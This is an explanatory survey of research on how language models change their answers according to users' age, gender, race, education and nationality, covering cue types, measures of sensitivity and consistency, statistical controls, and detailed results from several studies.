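# How consistently language models adapt their answers to users' age, gender, race, education and other sociodemographic attributes

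## What it means for a model to adapt to a user

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer based on the text they receive, which often includes information about the user that can change the answer. Sociodemographic adaptation is a change in the answer based on an attribute that places the user in a social group, such as age, gender, race, education, occupation or nationality. Some of this adaptation makes answers more useful and some is unfair, so much of the research focuses on measuring it.

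*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model's answer varied both with the user's gender and with how the model received that information. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, answered "yes" to a yes-or-no health question when it had no information about the user. When the user's message stated a gender ("I am ..."), the answer was "no" for women, men and non-binary people alike. When a line about the user stated it instead ("The user is ..."), the answer was "yes" for non-binary users only. Men's first names led to a "yes", and women's and unisex names to a "no". After an earlier conversation with the user, the answer was "yes" for every gender. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions in this set, such as whether a week of blurred vision calls for a visit to the emergency room, do not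 depend on the user's demographics. A single question cannot show how much of the pattern is chance, since the experiment drew the model's answers partly at random.

### How information about the user reaches the model

A chat model gets all its information about the user from its input. For each reply, the input consists of the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message. Any of these parts can contain a cue, meaning anything that signals an attribute of the user.

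The most explicit cue is a profile, which lists the user's attributes, such as "age: 45, education: Bachelor's". Experimenters like profiles because they can control exactly what the model receives. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, but memory features can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* explains that ChatGPT keeps details a user has asked it to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference, and can also draw on past chats. It lists files and connected apps as other places where remembered information can be stored. ChatGPT can therefore receive a fact that the user never mentioned in the current conversation. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, imitate a memory feature by putting a line marked as memory before the question.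 One version of the line gives the user's name as Tyrone, and another describes the user as a Black male.

A name is only statistical evidence of a person's group. Weeber and colleagues took first names from North Carolina's voter register and kept those for which 90% of the people with that name shared the attribute in question. No names meet this standard for non-binary people, so they used unisex names, which many men and women also have. Dialect is also imperfect evidence. Tonneau and colleagues rewrote questions in African American Vernacular English, changing "I have had unexplained weight loss" to "I done had unexplained weight loss", but they note that not all Black Americans speak the dialect and not all of its speakers are Black.

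Earlier turns of a conversation, the dialogue history, are the most natural cue because they are present whenever a message is not the user's first. Their content differs greatly between studies. In one history from Tonneau and colleagues' data, a Black man asks about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power without mentioning his race, so the model has only topic and style to go on. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic conversations generated with a language model. One simulated user opens by stating that he is 57, works in a clerical job in Serbia and has post-secondary schooling. The model has to infer only his working-class status, from his interest in short, affordable courses.

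Some signals never appear in the conversation. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from how long the account has existed, when it is usually active, how it is used and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if the model estimates that the user is under 18, an eligible account switches to a version for teenagers with extra safeguards and some limits on features.

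### Answering, predicting and speaking as a member

Adapting to a user can mean three different tasks, which are answering the user, predicting what the user would answer, and speaking as a member of a group. The 57-year-old clerk in Serbia might ask a chatbot how votes are counted in his country, and a good reply is correct and useful to him. A researcher might instead ask the model how much confidence this man has in elections, and a good reply is the one he would give himself. Or the researcher might tell the model to be a working-class Serbian man and ask for its opinion, in which case its replies should match the spread of opinions among real people of that description.

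*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field by whether the persona, the description of a person in the prompt, belongs to the model (role-playing) or to the user (personalisation). Predicting a user's answers fits neither category well, because the attributes are the user's but the model has to give the user's answer instead of its own. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) adds that scores for how faithfully a model maintains a character through a long dialogue do not apply to predicting a survey answer from a partial profile. Small changes of wording can also change which task a prompt sets. Among the nine common types of persona prompt in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), some begin "You are a...", others begin "Think of a..." and others imitate an interview.

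Experiments sometimes change the task along with the cue. In *Evaluating LLM Adaptation to Sociodemographic Factors* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025), the prompt with a profile asks a chatbot for "precise, personalized answers", while the prompt with a conversation begins "Assume you are me". If the answers differ, the reason could be the form of the cue or the instruction. The written reasoning of one model, QwQ-32B, shows how the task changed when the user was a 33-year-old chief technology officer from Micronesia and the question was how important time for personal or home life would be in an ideal job. With the profile, the model predicted what "he" would probably choose, although the prompt had asked for a personalised answer, and settled on "of utmost importance". With the conversation, it started from "assuming I'm the CTO" and chose "very important". The 2026 experiment has a similar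 problem, because the prompt without a profile asks for the model's "general perspective" and the prompt with one asks for an answer that reflects the user's situation. The measured effect of a profile therefore includes the effect of a new instruction.

Results on one task are only a partial guide to another. A model that predicts people's opinions well from their attributes has learned how the two are related, and it could draw on that when it answers those people. Accurate prediction doesn't show that it does so, and for a question about blurred vision it shouldn't. Studies of advice show that a cue about the user makes a difference in ordinary use, but they don't include the user's own opinions, which would be needed to check the model's assumptions about that user. Framing can matter even for factual questions. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) found that models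 answered these slightly better when the prompt described the person they were talking to than when it described the model itself.

When a model answers as a member of a group, its answer is weak evidence of what members think. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang and Morgenstern, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. Models prompted with an identity tended to give the view that outsiders hold of the group. The paper's explanation is that training text rarely records who wrote it, and when a text does name an identity, the writer may be a member of the group or an outsider.

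Adapting to a group can also hide disagreements within it. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had models rate texts from a group's perspective and compared the ratings with those of real annotators. Of the four women who rated one Reddit comment for offensiveness, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, given the profile of a woman, put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters are a small sample, but their ratings differed too much for any single answer to represent them.

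Matching an actual person is even harder than matching a description of one. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) gave vision-language models, which take images as well as text, a written persona of each participant and compared the models' choices with 30 choices that the participant had made. The persona did not bring any frontier model's choices detectably closer to the participant's, but examples of the participant's earlier choices helped.

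### Sensitivity, consistency and accuracy for the individual

This section distinguishes three properties. In their definitions, f(a, c) is a model's answer to a fixed question when the cue c conveys the user's attributes a, and h is the user's own answer.

Sensitivity is how much the answers change when the user's attributes change but the kind of cue stays the same, so it compares f(a, c) with f(b, c). Consistency is how similarly the model adapts when different cues convey the same attributes, so it compares f(a, c) with f(a, d). Accuracy for the individual is how well the adapted answer matches what the particular person thinks or needs. For opinions, that means comparing f(a, c) with h. Many studies also use the shift, which is the difference between the answer with a cue and the answer to the same question without one.

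None of the three shows whether a change is desirable. Tonneau and colleagues use "personalization" for how a model adapts within a group and "bias" for differences between groups where demographics should not affect the outcome. Research on personalization and research on bias both start from the same kind of change in a model's answers.

The table shows four imaginary models. Each answers a five-point question for two users, aged 25 and 65, who both chose 3 when they answered it themselves.

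| Imaginary model | Answers from a profile (age 25 / 65) | Answers from a conversation (age 25 / 65) | Sensitivity | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | None | Perfect | Poor |
| Reacts to the form of the cue | 1 / 5 | 5 / 1 | High | None | Poor |
| Stays near a common opinion | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | None | Weak | Good |
| Applies an age stereotype | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | High | Perfect | Poor |

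A model that ignores its users is perfectly consistent, because it treats everyone the same whatever cues it gets about them. A useful consistency score has to discount this. Zhong and colleagues do so by comparing each user's profile answers with answers from both that user's conversation and a different user's. If a model ignores users, its answers match equally well in both comparisons, so this consistency doesn't raise its score.

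The model that stays near a common opinion is accurate without adapting, because these two users happen to share its default. Zhong and colleagues found a similar result in practice: one model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched people's survey answers better with no information about them than with a profile. Another model in the same study, QwQ-32B, resembled the stereotyping model. It was the most consistent of seven models between profile and conversation, but its answers leaned towards what is typical of the user's group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that good personalisation requires more than consistency, though consistency is necessary.

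### Kinds of model, answer probabilities and questionnaires

Developers train a language model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Further training to follow instructions and give preferred answers turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind most chatbots. A reasoning model, such as QwQ-32B, has had additional training, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results), to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Some developers publish both the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model, and Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 such pairs to see what the later training changes. Much of the research relies on open models like these, which are often smaller or older than the best commercial ones.

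At every step, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probabilities of the option labels and rescale them to sum to one. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, five options receive 0.1, 0.7, 0.05, 0 and 0.15, so the model selects option 2, and 0.7 serves as a measure of its confidence. Probabilities can show changes too small to alter the written answer. If a new profile lowered the 0.7 to 0.5, for example, the model would still select option 2. However, the most probable first token does not always match the answer the model goes on to write, and instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer options, which complicates comparisons with base models. Weeber and colleagues scored written answers instead, reasoning that these are closer to what users experience.

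Two questionnaires supply many of the value questions. One is the Value Survey Module 2013, based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who compared national cultures. It has 24 questions, many about work, each with five options. Zhong and colleagues used 18 and left out those on emotions and health. The module reports only group averages, so researchers can use it to test whether a model's answers change and whether they agree across cues, but they can't check those answers against an individual's.

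The World Values Survey links each respondent's answers to that person's demographic details. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Zhong and colleagues drew 1,000 respondents from the survey and 55 questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. The questions include how important friends are in the respondent's life and whether competition is good or harmful. The answers record what people were willing to state on one occasion and are subject to the usual distortions of surveys. Researchers can use them to test whether a model predicts a person's opinions, but not whether its advice would serve that person well.

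## Sensitivity: separating the effect of a user's attributes from noise

A changed answer is evidence of sensitivity only if the user's attributes caused the change. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Rewording a question or reordering its options can also change the answer. A line about the user adds text to the prompt, which may affect the answer regardless of what the line says. Without controls, a study can mistake any of these effects for adaptation to the user.

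### Five controls

The most basic control is a baseline without any cue. Occhipinti and colleagues had all 23 of their models rate texts without a profile to measure how far a profile moved the ratings. Such a baseline can show that adding a profile changed the answer, but not whether the cause was the attributes or just the longer prompt. Some studies therefore keep the form of the prompt and remove only the information. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, included a baseline that reads like a profile but describes a person of "any gender, any race, any age". *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) starts from a neutral conversation and fills a few slots in it with details typical of a culture, leaving the rest unchanged. It measures how often the answer then differs from the one given after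 the neutral conversation.

Repeated sampling measures how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60 of 100 runs for men and in 55 of 100 for women. Chance typically produces gaps of about 7 percentage points between two such sets of runs, so a gap of 5 is no evidence of a gender effect. Researchers can also avoid sampling by reading the answer probabilities directly, as Occhipinti and colleagues did for all five ratings. If they do sample, they have to use the same settings for the prompts they compare. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used up to 20 answers per questionnaire item for prompts without a profile, at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). For prompts with profiles, it used one answer per profile at a temperature of 0.2. According to the paper, the first set of answers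 varies because of repeated generation, while the second also varies because the profiles differ. Comparing the two spreads would therefore not isolate the effect of the profiles.

Paraphrasing a prompt tests whether a result depends on its wording. The question and the user stay the same across versions, so any difference in the answers comes from the form of the prompt. Reversing the answer options tests whether the result depends on their order.

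Placebo attributes are personal details that should make no difference to a model's answers, such as a house number. They show how much a model reacts to any personal detail, relevant or not. Schäfer and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude rate the offensiveness of 1,500 texts and the politeness of 3,717. The real profiles listed gender, race, age, occupation and education. The placebo profiles used the same kind of sentence to list height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something the person enjoys. They report notable effects of gender, race and age, whereas earlier studies had found no consistent pattern.

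The last control is to shuffle the group labels. A researcher takes the answers a model has already given, randomly reassigns the labels "man" and "woman", and recalculates the difference between the groups, thousands of times. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same procedure can test whether a model's answers lean towards a stereotype of the user's own group, but it can't detect a wording effect if every answer came from the same wording.

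A related check, bootstrapping, recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data to estimate its uncertainty. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) applied it to medical exam questions with added details about the patient's cultural identity and background. The accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell by about 5 to 6 percentage points across groups. The paper calls the decline for Indigenous patients statistically reliable because the 95% interval excludes zero. For the medical model MedGemma-27B, the interval included zero for most groups, so those shifts could be due to chance.

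### Early tests with paraphrases and placebos

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, ran what was then the largest study of sociodemographic prompting, which means asking a model to answer as a person with a given profile would. They tested 17 instruction-tuned models on 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets, which people had labelled for toxicity, hate speech, stance or sentiment. The profiles combined gender, race, age range, education and political affiliation. For each text, they prompted the model with five profiles and compared the majority vote of the five resulting labels with the label it gave without a profile.

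Adding a profile changed a large share of the labels, in the most extreme cases more than 80% for the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Dolly-V2. But no text's label changed in every model, which suggests that the changes depended heavily on the model. Changing only the gender in the profile made little difference to the overall distribution of labels on the toxicity dataset. Adding a profile could therefore change many labels even when the model was not very sensitive to the attributes in it.

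The paraphrase test showed that some of this instability came from the wording of the instruction rather than the profile. Rewording the instruction changed 35% of the labels that OPT-IML, a model from Meta, gave on the sentiment dataset when the profile stayed the same, and 24% when there was no profile. On one toxicity dataset, rewording changed more of the labels from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, without a profile (19%) than with one (10%). A third format, which dropped the instruction and gave only the profile and the text, changed as many as 95% of OPT-IML's labels on one hate speech dataset. The 80% and the 35% come from different models, so they don't show that profiles matter more than wording.

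Beck and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how many labels a profile changed and how much it improved performance. Profiles raised accuracy on some datasets, including one of news comments, where InstructGPT went from 76% to 79%. But the researchers had no information about that dataset's annotators and used profiles from another dataset's annotators, so the gain can't come from matching the people who labelled the comments. It may come from taking a majority vote of five answers, which tends to be steadier than a single answer.

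In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) compared cultural cues with placebos, as a drug trial compares a drug with a sugar pill. A model that changes its answer for a Japanese user might also change it for someone who lives at number 44. They used nine kinds of cue, with 30 examples of each. They treated country, personal name, food and words for relatives as cultural cues, and disease, hobby, favourite programming language, favourite planet and house number as placebos.

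Each cue appeared in five wordings with 50 questions from each of four datasets, for a total of 270,000 runs per model. Two datasets cover regional etiquette and inferences that depend on culture, so their answers should differ between cultures. The other two, science questions from the MMLU benchmark and everyday moral judgements, were meant to be neutral. For each question, the researchers counted how often the model chose each option across the five wordings, then calculated how much those counts varied between cues. If a model responded to the cultural meaning of the cues, its answers would vary most when cultural cues were paired with cultural questions.

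Only GPT-4 behaved roughly this way. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with placebos as with cultural cues. Naming a country or a food changed as many as 15 of Llama's 50 science answers, and the changes followed no clear cultural pattern. "India" changed 7 answers, while "biryani", chosen to stand for the same country, changed 14. Llama judged the statement "I admired the neighbor's prized roses, so I picked them" acceptable for a learner of the programming language Groovy, explaining that the sentence was grammatical. For a learner of Java, it treated the question as ethical and judged the statement unacceptable.

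In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues add that a sizeable share of the questions in some supposedly neutral datasets are culturally sensitive, so some changes after a cultural cue may have been reasonable. This doesn't justify the changes after a placebo, because a house number has no bearing on whether picking someone's roses is acceptable. The models are now old, and 50 questions per dataset is a small sample. But the method still applies to newer models, and GPT-4's result shows that a model can at least partly pass the test.

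### A worked example

Zhong and colleagues reported in 2025 that models adjusted their answers to value questions particularly with age and education, so this example uses age, with invented numbers. A model rates the importance of free time from 1 to 5 for the profiles of a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. With the first wording, 100 runs per profile give averages of 2.4 and 2.9, respectively. If the individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0.28 to 0.72. This looks like clear evidence that the model rates free time as more important for older people.

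The researcher then tries four more wordings, again with 100 runs per profile.

| Wording | Average, age 25 | Average, age 65 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| B | 3.1 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| C | 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| D | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| E | 2.7 | 2.8 | +0.1 |
| Average | 2.76 | 2.78 | +0.02 |

The average difference is now 0.02. The five differences have a standard deviation of 0.37, so the standard error is 0.37/√5, or about 0.17. With only five wordings, the 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to +0.48. This includes zero, so there is no longer clear evidence of a general age effect.

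Running wording A 10,000 times per profile would have narrowed the interval to about 0.48 to 0.52, but it would not have revealed that the effect depends on the wording. The model does react to the age in the profile, since several of the differences are too large to be sampling noise, but the direction of the effect changes with the wording. The results also don't prove that age has no overall effect, because the interval across the five wordings is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

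### Scores that depend on the format

Later work found similar instability in larger models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. The study varied the format by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format changes often moved the models' answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble most.

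They found the same problem in a simulated hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models then rated their preference between the versions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. They tested significance by shuffling ratings between the two formats 10,000 times, applying the label-shuffling control to formats instead of groups.

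Sometimes the answer format creates the entire effect. Earlier research used forced-choice questions and concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues gave it a four-point scale without a neutral option, it also ranked some countries above others. With a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison between the 11 countries. The ranking therefore depended on leaving out the neutral option, although the model may have chosen "no preference" as a safe default rather than because it is indifferent.

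Even when told to answer from a country's perspective, the models were on average a worse guide to its opinions than people from another country. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the average distance between people in different countries. A prompt optimised on examples of human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such tests register their methods in advance, because so many reasonable choices can change the outcome.

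*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that some effects of format are systematic. It tested five models with 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. It used nine types of prompt, combining three ways of introducing the persona, including the interview, with three ways of indicating the group: a surname and title, an ordinary description or labelled categories. Every prompt came in two phrasings, so the researchers could compare the effect of changing the format with that of rewording the prompt.

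In one task, models wrote self-descriptions, and the researchers counted words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas. Using names or the interview format significantly reduced the differences between groups in all five models, but the choice of phrasing had no significant effect. The size of a group difference can therefore depend on how the prompt presents the group, even when paraphrases of that prompt give similar results. In an extreme case, Gemma-3-27B wrote 69.5% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English after English prompts such as "Think of a Hispanic woman". It wrote all of them in English when the prompt used the interview format or a surname.

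The format mattered less for survey answers. OLMo-2-7B came closest to real opinions, and its average distance from them fell from about 0.14 to 0.12 when the interview format stated the group explicitly. Random answers would have a distance of 0.25. The experiment did not vary the order of the options, which Khan and colleagues found can matter a great deal.

### Free-text answers

Most people ask chatbots for explanations, not ratings from 1 to 5, and differences between explanations are harder to detect. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, put 573 questions to 12 models from 23 July to 12 November 2024, most of them daily. They asked each question plainly and in 21 variations, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Some variations added a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic", and others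 added an instruction such as "Explain your reasoning".

To compare the answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the text, and calculated the cosine distance between embeddings. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. They compared only answers that the same model gave to the same question on the same day, so a model update could not be mistaken for an effect of the user's identity.

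This precaution was necessary. The models without internet access ran at temperature 0, which should remove random choice, yet their answers still varied from day to day. There were also lasting jumps. One in GPT-4o's answers in early October coincided with an announced update, but another on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models and had no clear explanation. A researcher who tested the models' answers to Democrats in August and to Republicans in September could have mistaken that jump for political bias.

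All the models were sensitive to demographic statements to some degree. Gemini models reacted most, followed by Claude and then GPT models, and the effects were largest for questions about the election's significance, the candidates and events. The method averages over all pairs of variations, including the plain instructions, so this ranking may partly reflect how readily a model changes its style on request. A limit on answer length also cut off many answers from models with web search while they were still restating the question, which made their answers look more alike than they were. The study used the developers' APIs instead of the consumer chatbots, which can behave differently.

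More basically, cosine distance can't distinguish a change of style from a change of meaning. To address this, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, returned to the election data. They asked people to rate, from 0 to 1, how much two answers to the same question from 4 November 2024 differed in substance. Having people rate every pair would have been too expensive, so GPT-5-mini rated all of them and people rated a random sample.

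Prediction-powered inference then uses the human ratings to correct the model's. Suppose people rate the sampled pairs as differing by 0.25 on average, while GPT-5-mini's average is 0.35 for those same pairs and 0.30 for all pairs. The model overestimates by 0.10 on the sample, so the simplest correction lowers its estimate for all pairs to 0.20. Emmenegger and colleagues improve on this by using other models and other pairs of user statements to learn how human and model ratings relate. Their main result is that this can make confidence intervals substantially narrower when human ratings are scarce. Human ratings still need a noise baseline, because two answers to an identical prompt can also differ in substance, and an effect of the user's identity would have to exceed that difference.

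## Consistency between a stated profile and a conversation

To test whether a model adapts in the same way to a profile and to a conversation, researchers need the same users in both formats. Most of the datasets available to Zhong and colleagues (2025) held conversations between two people, with descriptions such as "I'm a pet lover" instead of demographic details. The researchers therefore generated a career-advice conversation for each of 1,000 user profiles. They asked six open models 18 value questions about every user, once with the profile and once with the conversation.

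### Generating the conversations

The users came from a public dataset of simulated employees, with attributes such as age, education, occupation and nationality. One of them, the 33-year-old chief technology officer from Micronesia, had only a high school education and eight years of experience. This unlikely combination suggests that the attributes are largely independent. Independence makes it easier to separate the effects of age and education, but some of the users resemble few real people.

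Language models wrote the conversations in a loop. GPT-4o played the user, asking for career advice based on the profile. GPT-4o-mini checked that each question fitted the profile and was in the first person. GPT-4o also played the chatbot, which saw only the conversation so far, without the profile or any special instructions. The loop ended when the simulated user had no more questions or after five rounds. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4o-mini rewrote questions that failed the check, but in the pseudocode the program abandons the conversation instead. Abandoning conversations could have removed users whose details were hard to work into a question.

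Three postgraduates rated the user's questions in 50 of the conversations on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o rated those in all 1,000 conversations, ten times each, on the same scale. The last column shows how closely the two sets of ratings agreed on the 50 conversations.

| What they rated | GPT-4o's average | People's average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attributes mentioned | 4.14 | 3.64 | 0.75 |
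| Correctness of the attributes | 4.76 | 4.97 | 0.19 |
| Variety of the questions | 4.52 | 4.65 | 0.55 |
| Relevance to career advice | 4.63 | 4.26 | 0.67 |

These ratings suggest that the conversations were coherent and faithful to the profiles, although GPT-4o was judging questions it had written itself. The correctness scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines correctness as the number of attributes that the questions state correctly. That number can't be higher than the number of attributes they mention, yet both averages are higher, so the raters must have applied a different rule. Zhong and colleagues say the correlation for correctness is low because almost every conversation scored near the maximum, which left little variation.

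Zhong and colleagues describe the information in the conversations as implicit, but people found that the questions explicitly mentioned an average of 3.64 out of five attributes (first row). A user who writes "I'm 33 and work as a chief technology officer" has stated those facts as plainly as a profile does. The study therefore mostly compares a list of attributes with sentences that contain them, and only partly tests whether models can infer attributes from hints. The average conversation also left out more than one attribute, and a model can't respond consistently to an attribute that appears only in the profile.

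A preliminary test checked whether a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, could identify personal details from a conversation. It had to choose a speaker's trait from a list of ten, five of which were correct. Without being given examples, it chose correctly 82% of the time for one speaker and 86% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The conversations came from a different dataset and the traits were persona descriptions, so the result doesn't establish that the model could identify a user's education or nationality.

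### How answers moved with age, education, nationality and job

The six models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion), DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B. Each answered every question once per prompt. QwQ-32B answered in two steps, first writing out its reasoning freely and then giving its answer in a fixed format. Zhong and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the five answer options, assigning zero to any option outside the model's five most probable tokens.

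They first measured sensitivity within each format, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities, P and Q, are. The calculation averages them into a third set, M = (P + Q)/2, and then takes the average divergence of P and Q from M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

Here p, q and m are the probabilities of one option in P, Q and M, and each sum runs over the five options. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

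Suppose a model gives the options probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.05, 0 and 0.15 for one user. For a second user, 0.2 of the probability moves from option 2 to option 3, and the divergence between the two sets is about 0.065. If the 0.2 moves to option 5 instead, the divergence is about 0.042, even though option 5 is further from option 2 on the scale. The divergence is smaller because the measure ignores the order of the options, and option 5 already had a higher probability than option 3, so the same increase is a smaller relative change.

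To compare groups of users, Zhong and colleagues calculated a centroid for each group and question. This is the set of probabilities with the smallest total divergence from the model's answers for everyone in the group. It summarises how the model answers for these users and doesn't measure what real members of the group think. The distance between two groups is the divergence between their centroids, averaged over the 18 questions. The researchers reported each distance as a multiple of a baseline, which is the average distance between each group's centroid and the centroid of all users.

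For most models, the distance grew with the age gap in both formats. It was largest between users under 30 and users over 60. Education followed a similar pattern, and the distance was largest between users with a high school education and users with a doctorate.

The results for nationality and job depend more on how the researchers formed the groups. GPT-4o sorted the countries into "developed", "developing" and "Third World", and all six models answered differently for the three categories. The categories are too broad to show how a model treats people from any particular country. A text classifier sorted hundreds of job titles by field and seniority. Most models' answers were most alike for users in science and technology, while answers for users in business differed most from those for other fields. Answers for entry-level users differed most from those for senior managers, but less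 than expected from those for top executives. Zhong and colleagues suspect that this result comes from the classifier, which put few titles other than "Chief of Staff" among the senior managers and a wide mixture among the executives.

The baseline does not show how large a distance chance would produce. If a model ignored age, the centroids of the age groups would still differ slightly because each group contains different users. For small differences, the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like a squared distance, so if five equally large groups were scattered by chance, the average divergence between two groups would be about 2.5 times the average divergence between a group and the overall centre. A distance above the baseline is therefore not enough to show sensitivity to age, and shuffling the age labels would give a more useful comparison. The steady growth of the distance with the age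 gap is better evidence, because chance differences would not follow the order of the ages. The youngest and oldest groups could still stand out by chance if they contained few users.

Zhong and colleagues also found that models gave a high average probability to the option they chose, which the researchers interpret as a sign of genuine preferences. But instruction-tuned models often give high probabilities even when their answers fit people poorly. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, and its answers were further from real opinions than random answers.

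A model can be sensitive to user attributes in both formats and still adapt its answers inconsistently between them. Divergence measures how much answers differ but not in which direction, so a model that rated free time higher for older users in one format and lower in the other could produce the same distances in both. Consistency has to be measured separately, by comparing the two sets of answers for each user.

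### Earth Mover's Distance and the random pairing

For this comparison, Zhong and colleagues used only the option the model chose for each question, numbered from 1 to 5. Each user then has 18 numbers from the profile and 18 from the conversation. If each set of answers is pictured as piles of earth at five places in a row, Earth Mover's Distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other.

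Let F(x) be the share of a user's profile answers that are option x or lower, and G(x) the same share for the conversation answers. Written out for five options, the paper's formula is:

EMD = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

Suppose there are only four questions, and a model answers 1, 2, 2 and 4 when given the profile, and 2, 2, 3 and 5 when given the conversation.

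| Option x | F(x), profile | G(x), conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In this example, the two sets of answers differ by an average of 0.75 points per question on the answer scale, because three of the four answers moved by one point.

A model that gives everyone similar answers will seem consistent between a profile and a conversation even if it ignores who the user is. To correct for this, Zhong and colleagues measured the average distance between the answers a model gave with a user's profile and with that user's own conversation. They then divided it by the average distance when each profile was paired with a random other user's conversation. The ratio is 1 if it makes no difference whose conversation the model has. It would be 0 if the profile and the conversation always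 led to the same answers and those answers varied between users.

The first three columns of figures below are the paper's results. The last is the difference between the two distances.

| Model | Own conversation | Stranger's conversation | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.276 | 0.276 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.305 | 0.312 | 0.978 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.951 | 0.011 |
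| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.176 | 0.190 | 0.926 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.922 | 0.010 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.896 | 0.013 |

QwQ-32B had the lowest distance and the lowest ratio, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to its reasoning training. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's answers were no closer to the profile answers when it was given the user's own conversation than when it was given a stranger's.

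### How much of the agreement depends on the user

Even the best ratio is much nearer to 1 than to 0. For QwQ-32B, a user's own conversation matched the profile answers only about 10% better than a stranger's did. The difference of 0.013 points per question adds up to less than a quarter of a point over all 18 questions.

The absolute distances exaggerate how much the models differ in consistency. QwQ-32B's distance is 0.193 lower than Llama-3.1-8B's when the profile and conversation come from the same user, but it is also 0.187 lower when they come from different users. About 97% of QwQ-32B's apparent advantage is therefore unrelated to whose conversation it is. A stranger's conversation matched QwQ-32B's profile answers better (0.125) than a user's own conversation matched Llama-3.1-8B's (0.305). QwQ-32B may give more similar answers to everyone, or the change of format may affect it less.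 Neither would mean that it adapts more consistently to individual users.

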